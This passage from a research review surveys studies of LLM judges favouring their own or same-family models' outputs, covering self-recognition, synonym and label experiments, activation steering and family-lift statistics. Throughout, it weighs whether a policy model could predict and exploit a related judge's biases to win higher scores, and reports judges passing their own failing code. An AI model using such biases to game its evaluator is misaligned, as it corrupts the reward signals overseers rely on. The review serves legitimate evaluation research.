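Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar check in Anthropic's Claude models. He made Claude respond to an unrelated sentence with a word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he planted the concept of bread in Claude Opus 4.1's activations before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Planting the concept after the word had no such effect. The check was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that introspective abilities of this kind are very unreliable.

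These checks depend on traces from earlier in the same conversation. A judge that receives an answer in a new prompt has no record of planning it, even if the same model wrote it, so this ability can't explain self-preference in ordinary benchmarks. A policy asked to forecast its score straight after writing would have that record, but could learn from it only that it wrote the answer, which it can usually assume.

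### Recognising the Assistant's voice

A judge that sees a text in a new prompt has only the text itself as evidence of who wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in this situation, using one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries and nearly zero to having written human ones. It also denied writing famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, although it had memorised them and its entropy on them was very low, so low entropy alone is not enough to make Llama claim a text.

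Llama was about as confident of having written its base model's summaries as its own. It seems to label text as its own if it could have written it, even if it did not.

G. then had Llama write summaries as different characters and asked it, in its ordinary role as the Assistant, whether it had written them. The same model had written every one, but in a set of ten characters the average probability it gave to being the author ranged from 0.89 for the librarian's to 0.05 for the pirate's. Llama was recognising the voice that its training had given it, which it can stop using when asked. Its claims fell as the following gap grew:

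$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

The gap is how much more uncertain Llama is on character *p*'s text when it reads as the Assistant than when it reads as *p*. Across a larger set of 22 characters, the correlation between the gap and the claims was −0.81.

When Llama judged in the role of a distinctive character, such as a dragon or Shakespeare, it tended to claim a text as its own if it was more certain on that text as the character than it would have been as the Assistant, whoever had written it. For these characters, this comparison predicted Llama's claims best. G. also tried replacing the Assistant with other characters in the comparison, but for seven of the eight most distinctive judges the Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates. He suggests that the model in effect compares how likely the text is to have come from its current character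 and from the Assistant, but he didn't test this directly.

These claims of authorship, unlike the reports about prefills, do seem to involve entropy. When G. pushed Llama's activations along a direction associated with entropy, the average probability of a claim moved from 0.99 at one extreme to 0.05 at the other. So the separate mechanism that G. and Lindsey found for detecting prefills may not apply to every explicit judgement of authorship. But the push changed how likely Llama was to claim a summary whether Llama or a human had written it, and did not make Llama better at telling the two apart. The effect came mainly through the tokens before the summary.

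### What a policy could consult

Implicit recognition is better established than explicit recognition when the alternatives are other AI models. It appeared in all five large models in the five-by-five comparison, and general differences in how predictable each model's text is can't explain it. Explicit recognition is fairly well established when the alternative is human text, but it often disappears with text by similar models once length and formatting no longer provide clues.

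None of these studies shows that a policy can look up its output entropy on a draft and use it to forecast a score. A developer with access to the model's probabilities could calculate the entropy from outside. The tacit version of the four-step argument doesn't require the policy to look up its entropy, but it requires ratings to increase as certainty increases. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, not ratings, so their evidence doesn't establish this link.

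To choose between its own drafts, a policy would have to identify the one a judge would find most recognisable, but G. and Lindsey averaged over each author's answers without comparing several drafts of the same answer. G.'s characters come closest to such a comparison, because the same model produced both text that it readily identified as its own and text that it almost always identified as not its own. If recognition does drive preference, a same-model judge should favour a policy less when it answers as a pirate than when it answers in its usual voice. G. didn't ask Llama which summaries it preferred, so that work doesn't test this prediction.

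## How rewording, authorship labels and internal steering change a judge's preference

When a judge prefers texts it recognises as its own, the reason may be their authorship or some other feature that makes them both recognisable and appealing. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by changing an answer's wording, its stated author or the judge's internal activations.

### Replacing two words

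Mahbub and Feng tested whether a small change in wording would make a judge less likely to favour its own answer. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words. Each of five models picked an option and gave a short reason. The same models then judged pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

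The strongest judge, DeepSeek-V3, chose its own answer in 73% of its contests but should have won only 66%. When a judge's own answer was wrong, recognising the answer as its own had a correlation of 0.63 with choosing it.

The researchers then had an outside model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. All five judges became more likely to choose the competitor's correct answer over their own wrong one. Four more judges, whose results are in the table, shifted the same way.

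| Judge | Chose the competitor's right answer, before | After | Identified its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Human raters who compared 500 answers before and after the synonym swaps found no difference in quality, which suggests that the swaps did not simply make the answers worse. The effect also depended on whether the judge had written one of the answers, and was much smaller when it had written neither.

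That relation need not involve recognition that the model can report. Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of cases and changed its verdicts the most after the swap.

Familiarity could also explain the result. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of swapping in synonyms from programs that detect machine-written text, which rely on small edits making a text much less predictable to the model that wrote it. Suppose two tokens in a 30-token answer each have a probability of 0.5, and each is replaced with a synonym that has a probability of 0.01. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of $50^{2/30}$, or about 1.3. The swap therefore makes the text less familiar as well as less recognisable, and the experiment can't show which change matters.

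When two versions of one answer were each compared with the same competing answer, the judge rated the version in its own words more favorably. This is relevant to whether a policy can predict which of its drafts a same-model judge will prefer. The difference would probably be smaller between two drafts that the policy wrote itself, since both would be in its usual wording.

The swap also made some judges reject their own right answers. Accuracy over all pairs with one right answer rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

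### Rewriting the competitor's answer

Mahbub and Feng tested whether judges respond only to style by having each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, which gave both answers the same style. A preference based only on style should have disappeared, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. The researchers conclude that when style no longer separates the answers, a judge chooses the one it agrees with and assumes it wrote that one.

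The synonym result suggests that shallow features of style partly influence the judge's preference, but the paraphrase result is evidence against their being the whole cause. The preference that remains may be ordinary error, as in the Sydney example.

A simpler explanation for both results is that judges dislike edited text. The edited answer lost support in both tests, whether it was the judge's own (in the synonym test) or the competitor's (in the paraphrase test). Ratings from outside judges and humans make this explanation unlikely for the synonyms, but Mahbub and Feng describe no similar check for the paraphrases. A judge may also weaken the argument when it paraphrases an answer it thinks is wrong.

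In another test, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's wrong option with the competitor's reasoning, and the competitor's right option with reasoning by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option, which they had originally rejected, while the two weaker judges became less likely to choose it. Mahbub and Feng interpret the stronger judges' result as a preference for familiar style, but the content of the reasoning may also have persuaded them, since a strong model may argue well for the right option when asked to.

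A test on programming problems kept the content more nearly constant. An outside model rewrote two Llama judges' failing programs in a different coding style without changing their output on the tests. Llama-3.3-70B then chose the opponent's working program more often for five of six opponents, and Llama-3.1-70B did so for three. Against GPT-3.5, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, but it identified about 14% of its own programs both before and after the rewriting. The individual figures are rough because there were at most a few dozen problems per opponent, but the preference again changed without much change in reported recognition.

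### Comparing length, perplexity and recognition

Pombal and colleagues compared three possible causes of self-preference on tasks where a program can check the judge's verdict. One of these tasks was LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too lenient with its own failing code. In another, IFEval, the judge had to say whether an answer followed instructions such as avoiding commas. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

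$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{judge passes its own output} \mid \text{the output fails})}{\text{average } P(\text{judge passes an unrelated model's output} \mid \text{the output fails})}$$

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38% of failed tests and unrelated models' code on only 1.9%, a ratio of 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Since GPT-5 is a strong programmer, its mistakes may be harder to find. Difficulty explains only part of the result, because the ratio was still between 7 and 15 among programs that the twelve judges as a group found about equally hard to assess. The exception was the easiest programs, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

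Length mattered most for code. The ratio across all twelve judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own programs to 5.32 for the longest. It rose only slightly with length on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, and showed no clear trend on IFEval. Long programs may be harder to check, or they may give a judge more signs of its own habits.

To test familiarity, the researchers looked at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The ratio there was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so this control for perplexity did not remove self-preference for code. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Within such a broad group, though, a judge's own programs could still be more predictable to it than the others. The judges' own outputs were too rare in the other quarters for a useful comparison.

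The researchers also asked nine open judges whether they had written each output. The table gives the ratios for outputs where the judge answered yes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Judge did not recognise the output | Judge recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) |
| IFEval | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) |
| HealthBench | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) |

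The LiveCodeBench result is what the recognition view predicts. Judges were lenient with their own failing code only when they recognised it. When they did not, they were stricter with it than with unrelated models' code.

But as in earlier recognition tests, judges may say they wrote the programs they find convincing, which would produce the same difference even if recognition had no effect. Some models also claim nearly every program and others almost none, so the two columns may partly compare different judges. It would help to know whether judges also pass other models' failing code when they mistake it for their own, but the researchers made this comparison only for the judges' own outputs.

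The other benchmarks support the recognition view less strongly. On IFEval, the two ratios are close. On HealthBench, judges showed almost no self-preference even for answers they recognised, although the reference was a majority vote of five models, all from families that also supplied judges.

### Removing the prose

Chae and colleagues removed differences in style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints about events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times. The models' choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

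Every model then scored all 300 sets, without labels, from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story would have a point) and "dimensionality" (whether the constraints give each other meaning). Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its sets among the best.

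To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted this equation:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selector}} + w_{\text{set}}$$

"Self" is 1 when a judge scores its own set and 0 otherwise. The last three terms account for how generous the judge is, how good the selecting model's sets generally are and how good this particular set is. $\beta_S$ is the self-preference that remains after these adjustments.

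With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was +0.181 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). It fell to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every set one of two neighbouring scores. A judge that barely distinguishes between sets can seem to favour itself. If it gives every set a 6, while other judges give its sets a 3 and everyone else's a 5, the equation will count the 6 for its own sets as favouritism.

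This null result is an average, and individual judges may differ. A second analysis included all ten judges and allowed the self-preference effect to vary between them. The estimate remained +0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, and the standard deviation across judges was 0.41. Some judges may therefore favour their own choices while others mark them down, so a policy that predicts one particular judge can't rely on that judge's bias being zero.

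Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against the familiarity view, because a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This objection is fair if familiarity means a preference for certain kinds of content, but weaker if it means a preference for low perplexity. All the sentences came from the same pool and the researchers shuffled their order, so there was little difference in wording to produce a preference based on perplexity.

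The result is also consistent with the recognition view, because a pattern that a classifier detects across many sets may be too faint for a judge to notice in one. The task also had no right answers, so judges couldn't favour their own sets because of shared factual errors, which may explain Mahbub and Feng's paraphrase result.

### Labelling a set as the judge's own

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues tested whether a label alone could create a preference. For each judge, they made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own 30 sets with another model's set that the judge had scored almost identically without labels. Some of the judge's sets appeared in more than one pair. They then showed the judge one set at a time, with a prompt that called it either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model". Each set appeared under both labels, so half the labels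 were false.

| Who chose the set | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for tellability, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for dimensionality. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. The matching ensured that sets by different authors would get similar scores, so the small difference between the rows is not evidence that authorship is irrelevant in general.

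All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own than to sets labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less under the "own" label.

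Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

These results support the recognition view's claim that a judge scores work differently when it believes the work is its own. They don't show that a judge forms this belief from unlabelled text, which the view also claims. The prompt also told judges that the selector had picked the set as "most useful", so a judge may have been trying to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision.

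If a policy has information that its judge will see an "own" label, it could predict a higher score, but the label would not help it choose between drafts.

### Changing the judge's identity

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed which model the judge was supposed to be. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names next to each word. GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT over Claude 90% of the time on its public website, but only 51% of the time, which is close to chance, through the interface that developers and researchers use.

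The likely reason is that the website's hidden instructions identify GPT-4o as ChatGPT. The developer interface has no such instructions, and when the researchers asked GPT-4o there which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Claude 91% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they told it that it was Claude. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, so it doesn't depend on a model's existing reputation.

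The assigned identity also affected practical recommendations. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. When assigned the ChatGPT identity, it gave a GPT-powered version 5.74 and a Gemini-powered version 5.62. When assigned the Gemini identity, it gave the GPT-powered version 5.60 and the Gemini-powered version 5.88. Across similar tests with job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, two models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 cases.

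This is evidence that preferences can follow a stated identity, but Lehr and colleagues measured attitudes to names, people and products, not to answers the model had written. A model told that it is Gemini may also just be playing that role. The preference largely survived an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference. These results make it less likely that the model was simply complying or reacting to the name, but it could still play Gemini while trying to sound neutral.

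### Why labels had different effects in the medical study

Chae and colleagues' labels created a preference of about 0.4 points, but when Ansari and colleagues attached model names to medical answers, self-preference fell by about 8%. With true labels alone, Chae and colleagues' judges gave their own sets 4.92 and other models' sets 4.48, after scoring them almost equally without labels, so the use of false labels doesn't explain why the two studies differ.

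A more plausible explanation is that "your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, whereas a model's name does so only if the judge can match that name to itself. The experiments with GPT-4o show that a model may not be able to do this without an instruction. The judges in the medical study are newer and may be better at it, but a label such as "Claude Opus 5" still requires this extra step and also brings in the model's reputation.

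The two studies also gave judges different evidence before any labels appeared. The medical answers contained each model's prose and clinical opinions, and judges already clearly favoured their own answers, so names may have added little. In the story task, judges showed little average preference without labels, so labels could have a larger effect. Earlier tests on news summaries fit this explanation, since true labels barely increased GPT-4's already strong preference for its own summaries.

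The scoring format may also matter, because a label can easily change the score for a single set but changes a rank only if it moves one answer past another in a direct comparison. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already placed their own answers near the top, so labels could hardly raise them further.

On this account, the two results are compatible because a belief about authorship can change a score, but a judge can also favour its own answers for other reasons. Labelling the medical answers as "your own" or "another model's", both correctly and incorrectly, would test whether the wording of the labels caused the disagreement.

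### Steering the judge's preference

Researchers can also try to change a preference by altering the judge's activations. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three models from other families decided which summary was better. The researchers counted Llama's preference for its own summary as justified if the panel agreed and unjustified if it disagreed.

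They used two methods to find a direction in which to push Llama's activations. The averaging method subtracted Llama's average activations during biased choices from its average activations during unbiased ones. The optimisation method searched for a direction that made the panel's choice more likely and Llama's original choice less likely. For comparison, they used direct preference optimisation to train Llama on examples of good and bad verdicts.

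The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed. An ideal correction would reverse all the verdicts in the first column of figures and none in the other two. "Labels" means that the prompt identified which summary was Llama's.

| Method | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Justified choice of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
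| Averaging, labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimisation, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimisation, labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaging method corrected 97% of the unjustified verdicts, but it also reversed most of Llama's justified choices of its own summary. It changed few of the verdicts where Llama had already chosen GPT-3.5's summary. The direction therefore seems to push Llama away from its own summaries, whether or not they are better. Preference training corrected only half of the unjustified verdicts but reversed far fewer correct ones.

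Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that unjustified and justified self-preference may correspond to different directions, or not to single directions. They also warn that the order of the summaries affected Llama's choices and may have interfered with the averaging method.

The averaging method worked without labels, which suggests that Llama's activations contain some information that separates its own summaries from GPT-3.5's. But with only one competing model, the direction could represent length, detail or any other feature on which the two sets of summaries differed, rather than authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier found a direction that controls whether a similar Llama model claims to have written a text. A more direct test of the recognition view would be to steer a judge along that direction and check whether its preferences change as well as its claims.

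## Whether the preference extends to other models of the same family

Most of the judges described so far scored their own text. When the judge is another model from the policy's family rather than a copy of the policy, the four-step argument depends on its third step, that the judge shares the policy's preferences. Self-preference doesn't guarantee this, because a model may favour its own text for writing habits that other models in the family lack.

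### What relatives share

A model family is usually a set of models that one developer releases under one name, but those models can be related in different ways. The families that Awuni and colleagues studied each had two sizes of one generation, such as Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters. In *Play Favorites*, the Claude family includes successive generations, from Claude v2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pombal and colleagues put GPT-5 in the same family as GPT-OSS 120B, an open model.

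The most closely related models start from the same base model and differ only in later training. Models of different sizes have separate weights, but their developer may train them on much the same text, which can lead them to make the same factual errors. The developer may also use the same example answers and rewards in post-training, which gives the models a similar style and perhaps similar standards for a good answer. Post-training may affect the preference more than the base model does, since G. and Lindsey found that a model's greater certainty on its own text appeared only after post-training. If so, two models with the same base but different post-training could have a fairly weak preference for each other's answers.

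Models in the same family often contain different factual knowledge. If a small model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a larger model in the family has learned that it is Canberra, the larger model will mark the answer wrong. Developers also change the style they train their models to write in between generations.

Models from different families can also be related. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data or on the outputs of other models. The model that judges most like a given policy could therefore come from another company.

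### The four-family study

Awuni and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all open models from 2024. They collected answers from each family to 194 open-ended prompts and used one judge from each family to compare them. For each prompt, every judge saw all six pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts.

According to the paper, no judge scored its own text. Since the main judges were the larger models, their smaller siblings must have written the answers, although the paper doesn't give the sizes of the models that wrote them. If so, the judges in two reruns with smaller models were scoring their own answers. Those reruns gave average lifts of 4.6 and 6.6 percentage points, no higher than the main result of 6.7. That would fit the estimate by Ansari and colleagues, in their medical study, that judges favoured a sibling almost as much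 as themselves.

An answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. If a judge picked a different answer when the order was swapped, both answers got 0.5. A family's *support* from a judge is its average score across all its comparisons.

#### Why the obvious comparison misleads

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a support of 0.620. One way to look for favouritism is to compare this with its average support for the other three families. Each contest is worth one point and each family appears in half the contests, so a judge's four support figures always add up to 2. The other three families therefore averaged (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460, and the Qwen judge seems to favour its own family by 16.0 percentage points.

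But Qwen's answers may have been better, and then even a fair judge would show a gap. Awuni and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.544, so the family lift is only 7.6 points.

In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family of answers, the first comparison runs along a row and the second down a column. The support that judge *j* gives family *c* is

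$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how highly the whole panel rates family *c*'s answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from judge *j* in particular. The values of *b* add up to zero across the families, and the values of $\gamma$ add up to zero along every row and down every column. For family *f*, the other three entries in its judge's row must then average $0.5 - (b_f + \gamma_{ff})/3$, while the other three in its column average $0.5 + b_f - \gamma_{ff}/3$. Subtracting each from $P(f,f)$ gives

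$$\text{row gap} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}) \qquad \text{column gap} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The quality term $b_f$ cancels in the column gap but not in the row gap. Qwen's answers averaged 0.563 across all four judges, so $b$ is 0.063 and $\gamma$ is 0.057. Quality therefore accounts for 8.4 of the 16.0 points in the row gap.

The table gives all figures in percentage points. The row gaps for Llama and Gemma are calculated the same way from their own judges' support.

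| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Row gap | Family lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |

Yi shows the opposite error to Qwen. The Yi judge seemed perfectly fair along its row, because the weakness of Yi's answers cancelled out the judge's extra support for them. The lift averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), or about one extra win in every fifteen contests.

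#### How secure the four lifts are

A family can have a positive lift even if its own judge is fair. When the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges favour their own families, they give Llama less support, which makes the Llama judge look generous to Llama by comparison. If each judge takes this support evenly from the other families, the table implies that about 2.1 of Llama's 3.4 points come from the other judges' favouritism and 1.3 from the Llama judge's own.

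Judge error can also produce a lift, as it can in the medical rankings. The other judges gave Yi's answers 42.1%, so a Yi judge that guessed every time would show a lift of 7.9 points without favouring any model, and the actual lift was 7.6. Qwen's lift could partly come from its judge being the most consistent of the four, because a consistent judge moves good answers further above 50%. Gemma's lift is the hardest to explain without favouritism. The other judges put its answers below 50%, and guessing would have raised them only to 50%, but Gemma's own judge put them above it.

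Awuni and colleagues tested whether differences in answer quality could explain the effect. In their statistical model, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.31, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. Adjusting for estimated quality, length and several other features raised the figure slightly, to 1.35. On a subset of pairs, they also adjusted for the verdicts of two human annotators, which again barely changed the effect. These verdicts are noisy, because the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. None of the adjustments accounts for differences in how well judges recognize better answers.

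The overall lift was positive in all 72 variations on the analysis, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge reduced it the most, to 3.7 points. The rerun with 66 prompts and the smaller judges at full numerical precision gave an overall lift of 6.6 points. In that rerun, the lifts for Gemma and Yi remained clearly positive, but the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero.

### How much of the lift is familiarity

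For each answer, Awuni and colleagues recorded the average log-probability that the judge gave its tokens, using the first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 when judge and author were relatives and −1.38 when they weren't. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4:

$$e^{0.69} \approx 2.0 \qquad e^{1.38} \approx 4.0$$

A judge typically assigned a probability of about a half to each token of an answer from another model in its family, and about a quarter to each token of an answer from an unrelated model. Every judge and every author counts equally in both averages, so the difference comes from the match between judge and author, rather than from some authors being formulaic or some judges assigning high probabilities to all text.

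When the researchers added this measure to their model, the coefficient for sharing a family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The relative's chance of winning an evenly matched contest falls from about 57% to about 53%. Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference.

Part of the problem is that the coefficient measures a change in the logarithm of the odds, and such coefficients can change when an analyst adds a new variable, even one unrelated to family. Suppose that sharing a family multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 4. On some questions this raises its chance from 20% to 50%, and on an equal number of others from 50% to 80%. An analyst who pools the questions will see the chance rise from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.4. The family effect is the same on every question, but its measured size depends on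 whether the analyst separates the two kinds. This kind of distortion may affect the 61% figure.

A more serious possibility is that shared training makes responses both easier for the judge to predict and more likely to win. Suppose a developer trains two models in the same family to open with a direct answer, and one then judges the other. The judge would predict such openings well and also rate them highly because its own training rewarded them. Adjusting for predictability would shrink the family coefficient, but an equally direct opening in less predictable words might win just as often. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the study didn't measure.

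Settling this would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. Mahbub and Feng's synonym swaps nearly do this for a judge's own text, but the test needs to be repeated with text from another model in the same family. The difference between 57% and 53% is still useful to someone who only wants to predict verdicts, since prediction doesn't require a causal relationship.

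### Order matters more than family

In 55.4% of cases, a judge in the four-family study picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Ordinary uncertainty can't produce a rate this high. A judge that votes for its preferred answer with probability *p* each time will reverse itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above one half, so judges that reverse more often must be responding to position.

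When the order of the two answers was swapped, Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, Yi 53.4%, Llama 47.3% and Qwen 42.1%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability *q* reverses with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so Gemma's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. On this simple model, a policy given only the order of the answers could predict Gemma's verdict correctly 88% of the time. Adding the information that Gemma belongs to the same model family would shift the policy's estimate by 8.4 points.

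Averaging over both orders protects the family lift from this bias but also shrinks it, because a pair counts as a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order. Among the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't offer this as a better estimate, since these pairs overrepresent judges such as Qwen that change their verdicts less often, and may overrepresent particular kinds of question.

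The study also leaves out commercial judges, and tasks such as mathematics and programming where an answer is right or wrong.

### Claude and GPT judges

*Play Favorites* covers some of the commercial models. The researchers, at Amazon Web Services, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models in the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. All nine models then scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy, and so did three trained human raters. In simplified notation, the researchers fitted

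$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{human} + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda_F \cdot \text{relative} + \eta_d$$

The term $\delta_j$ describes how generous judge *j* is, $\beta_j$ describes how closely it follows the human score, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for the quality being scored. "Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer, and "relative" is 1 when another model in its family did. Because an answer never counts as both, $\lambda_F$ measures family preference separately from self-preference.

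In *Play Favorites*, Claude and GPT judges gave their relatives higher scores than the human ratings warranted, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The Llama result is closer to the four-family study's than it first appears, because Llama's lift in that study was small and much of it may have come from the other judges. The scoring format may also explain some of the difference between the studies, since *Play Favorites* used individual scores, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in individual scoring.

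Family preference and self-preference didn't always occur together. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no preference for their own answers, yet the researchers report that all the Claude judges tended to favour other Claude models. This would be odd if family preference were a weaker form of self-preference, because a judge should then favour itself at least as much as the rest of its family. It would make more sense if the Claude models shared a standard for good answers and some met it better than others.

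The human scores are an imperfect measure of quality. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers got high marks, so much of that agreement could be chance. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28. Because the scores are noisy, the statistical model corrects too little for quality, and some of the remaining difference in quality may be counted as bias. This error should make a judge look too generous to stronger models in its family and too harsh to weaker ones, so it doesn't obviously create a preference for the whole family. The family results for Claude and GPT also held up when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of other models, and when they controlled for length.

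The effects were small in absolute terms. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, about the size of the self-preference the researchers measured. When models score this close together, a difference of that size can determine which ranks higher. Pombal and colleagues left out each judge's own outputs and likewise found that judges were too lenient with failures by other models in their family, on tasks where a program can check the verdict.

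### Family name or similar judgement

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that chose the same answers as the judges did. This pattern held across all 39 models in the study, not only within families, and most of the models were unrelated to any given judge. Some benchmarks leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid self-preference, but Goel and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the ranking still includes models whose answers resemble the judge's.

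Their similarity measure does not depend on who built the models. Suppose that a policy and a judge each get 60% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 41% of questions, because they will both be right on 36% and happen to choose the same wrong option on another 5%. A pair that agrees on 70% has a similarity of (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49, while a pair that agrees on 45% has a similarity of only about 0.06. The first pair might well come from the same family and the second from different families, but the reverse is also possible.

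If the preference depends on similarity, a policy with information only about its judge's family has a rough proxy for that similarity. A direct test would compare models from the judge's family with models from other families that are equally similar to the judge. The four-family study comes closest, though it measured similarity by token probabilities rather than shared mistakes. After it adjusted for similarity, a smaller family effect remained. This might be a real effect of family or similarity that 400 characters of text can't capture.

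Similarity also predicted scores less well for some of the stronger judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B but 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. It was 0.65 for both of Google's Gemma judges, which have 9 and 27 billion parameters. A judge that can produce the right answer relies less on guesses, so a shared misconception will help a policy less when the judge from the same family is much stronger.

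Goel and colleagues also report that as models from different developers become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. The four-step argument requires a policy to predict the scores of a judge from its own family better than those of an equally competent judge from another family. That advantage will shrink if judges from other families come to make the same mistakes as judges from the policy's own. A policy might then predict any strong judge's scores fairly well from its own opinion, even where the judge is mistaken, and the judge's family would hardly matter.

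The same researchers also trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models, and the strong model gained more when the two were less alike. A weaker model that makes different mistakes can correct some of the strong model's mistakes. The experiment used the weaker model's answers as labels and didn't use its scores as a reward, but a closely related judge may likewise improve a policy less than a more different judge would.

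### From other models' answers to a policy's own drafts

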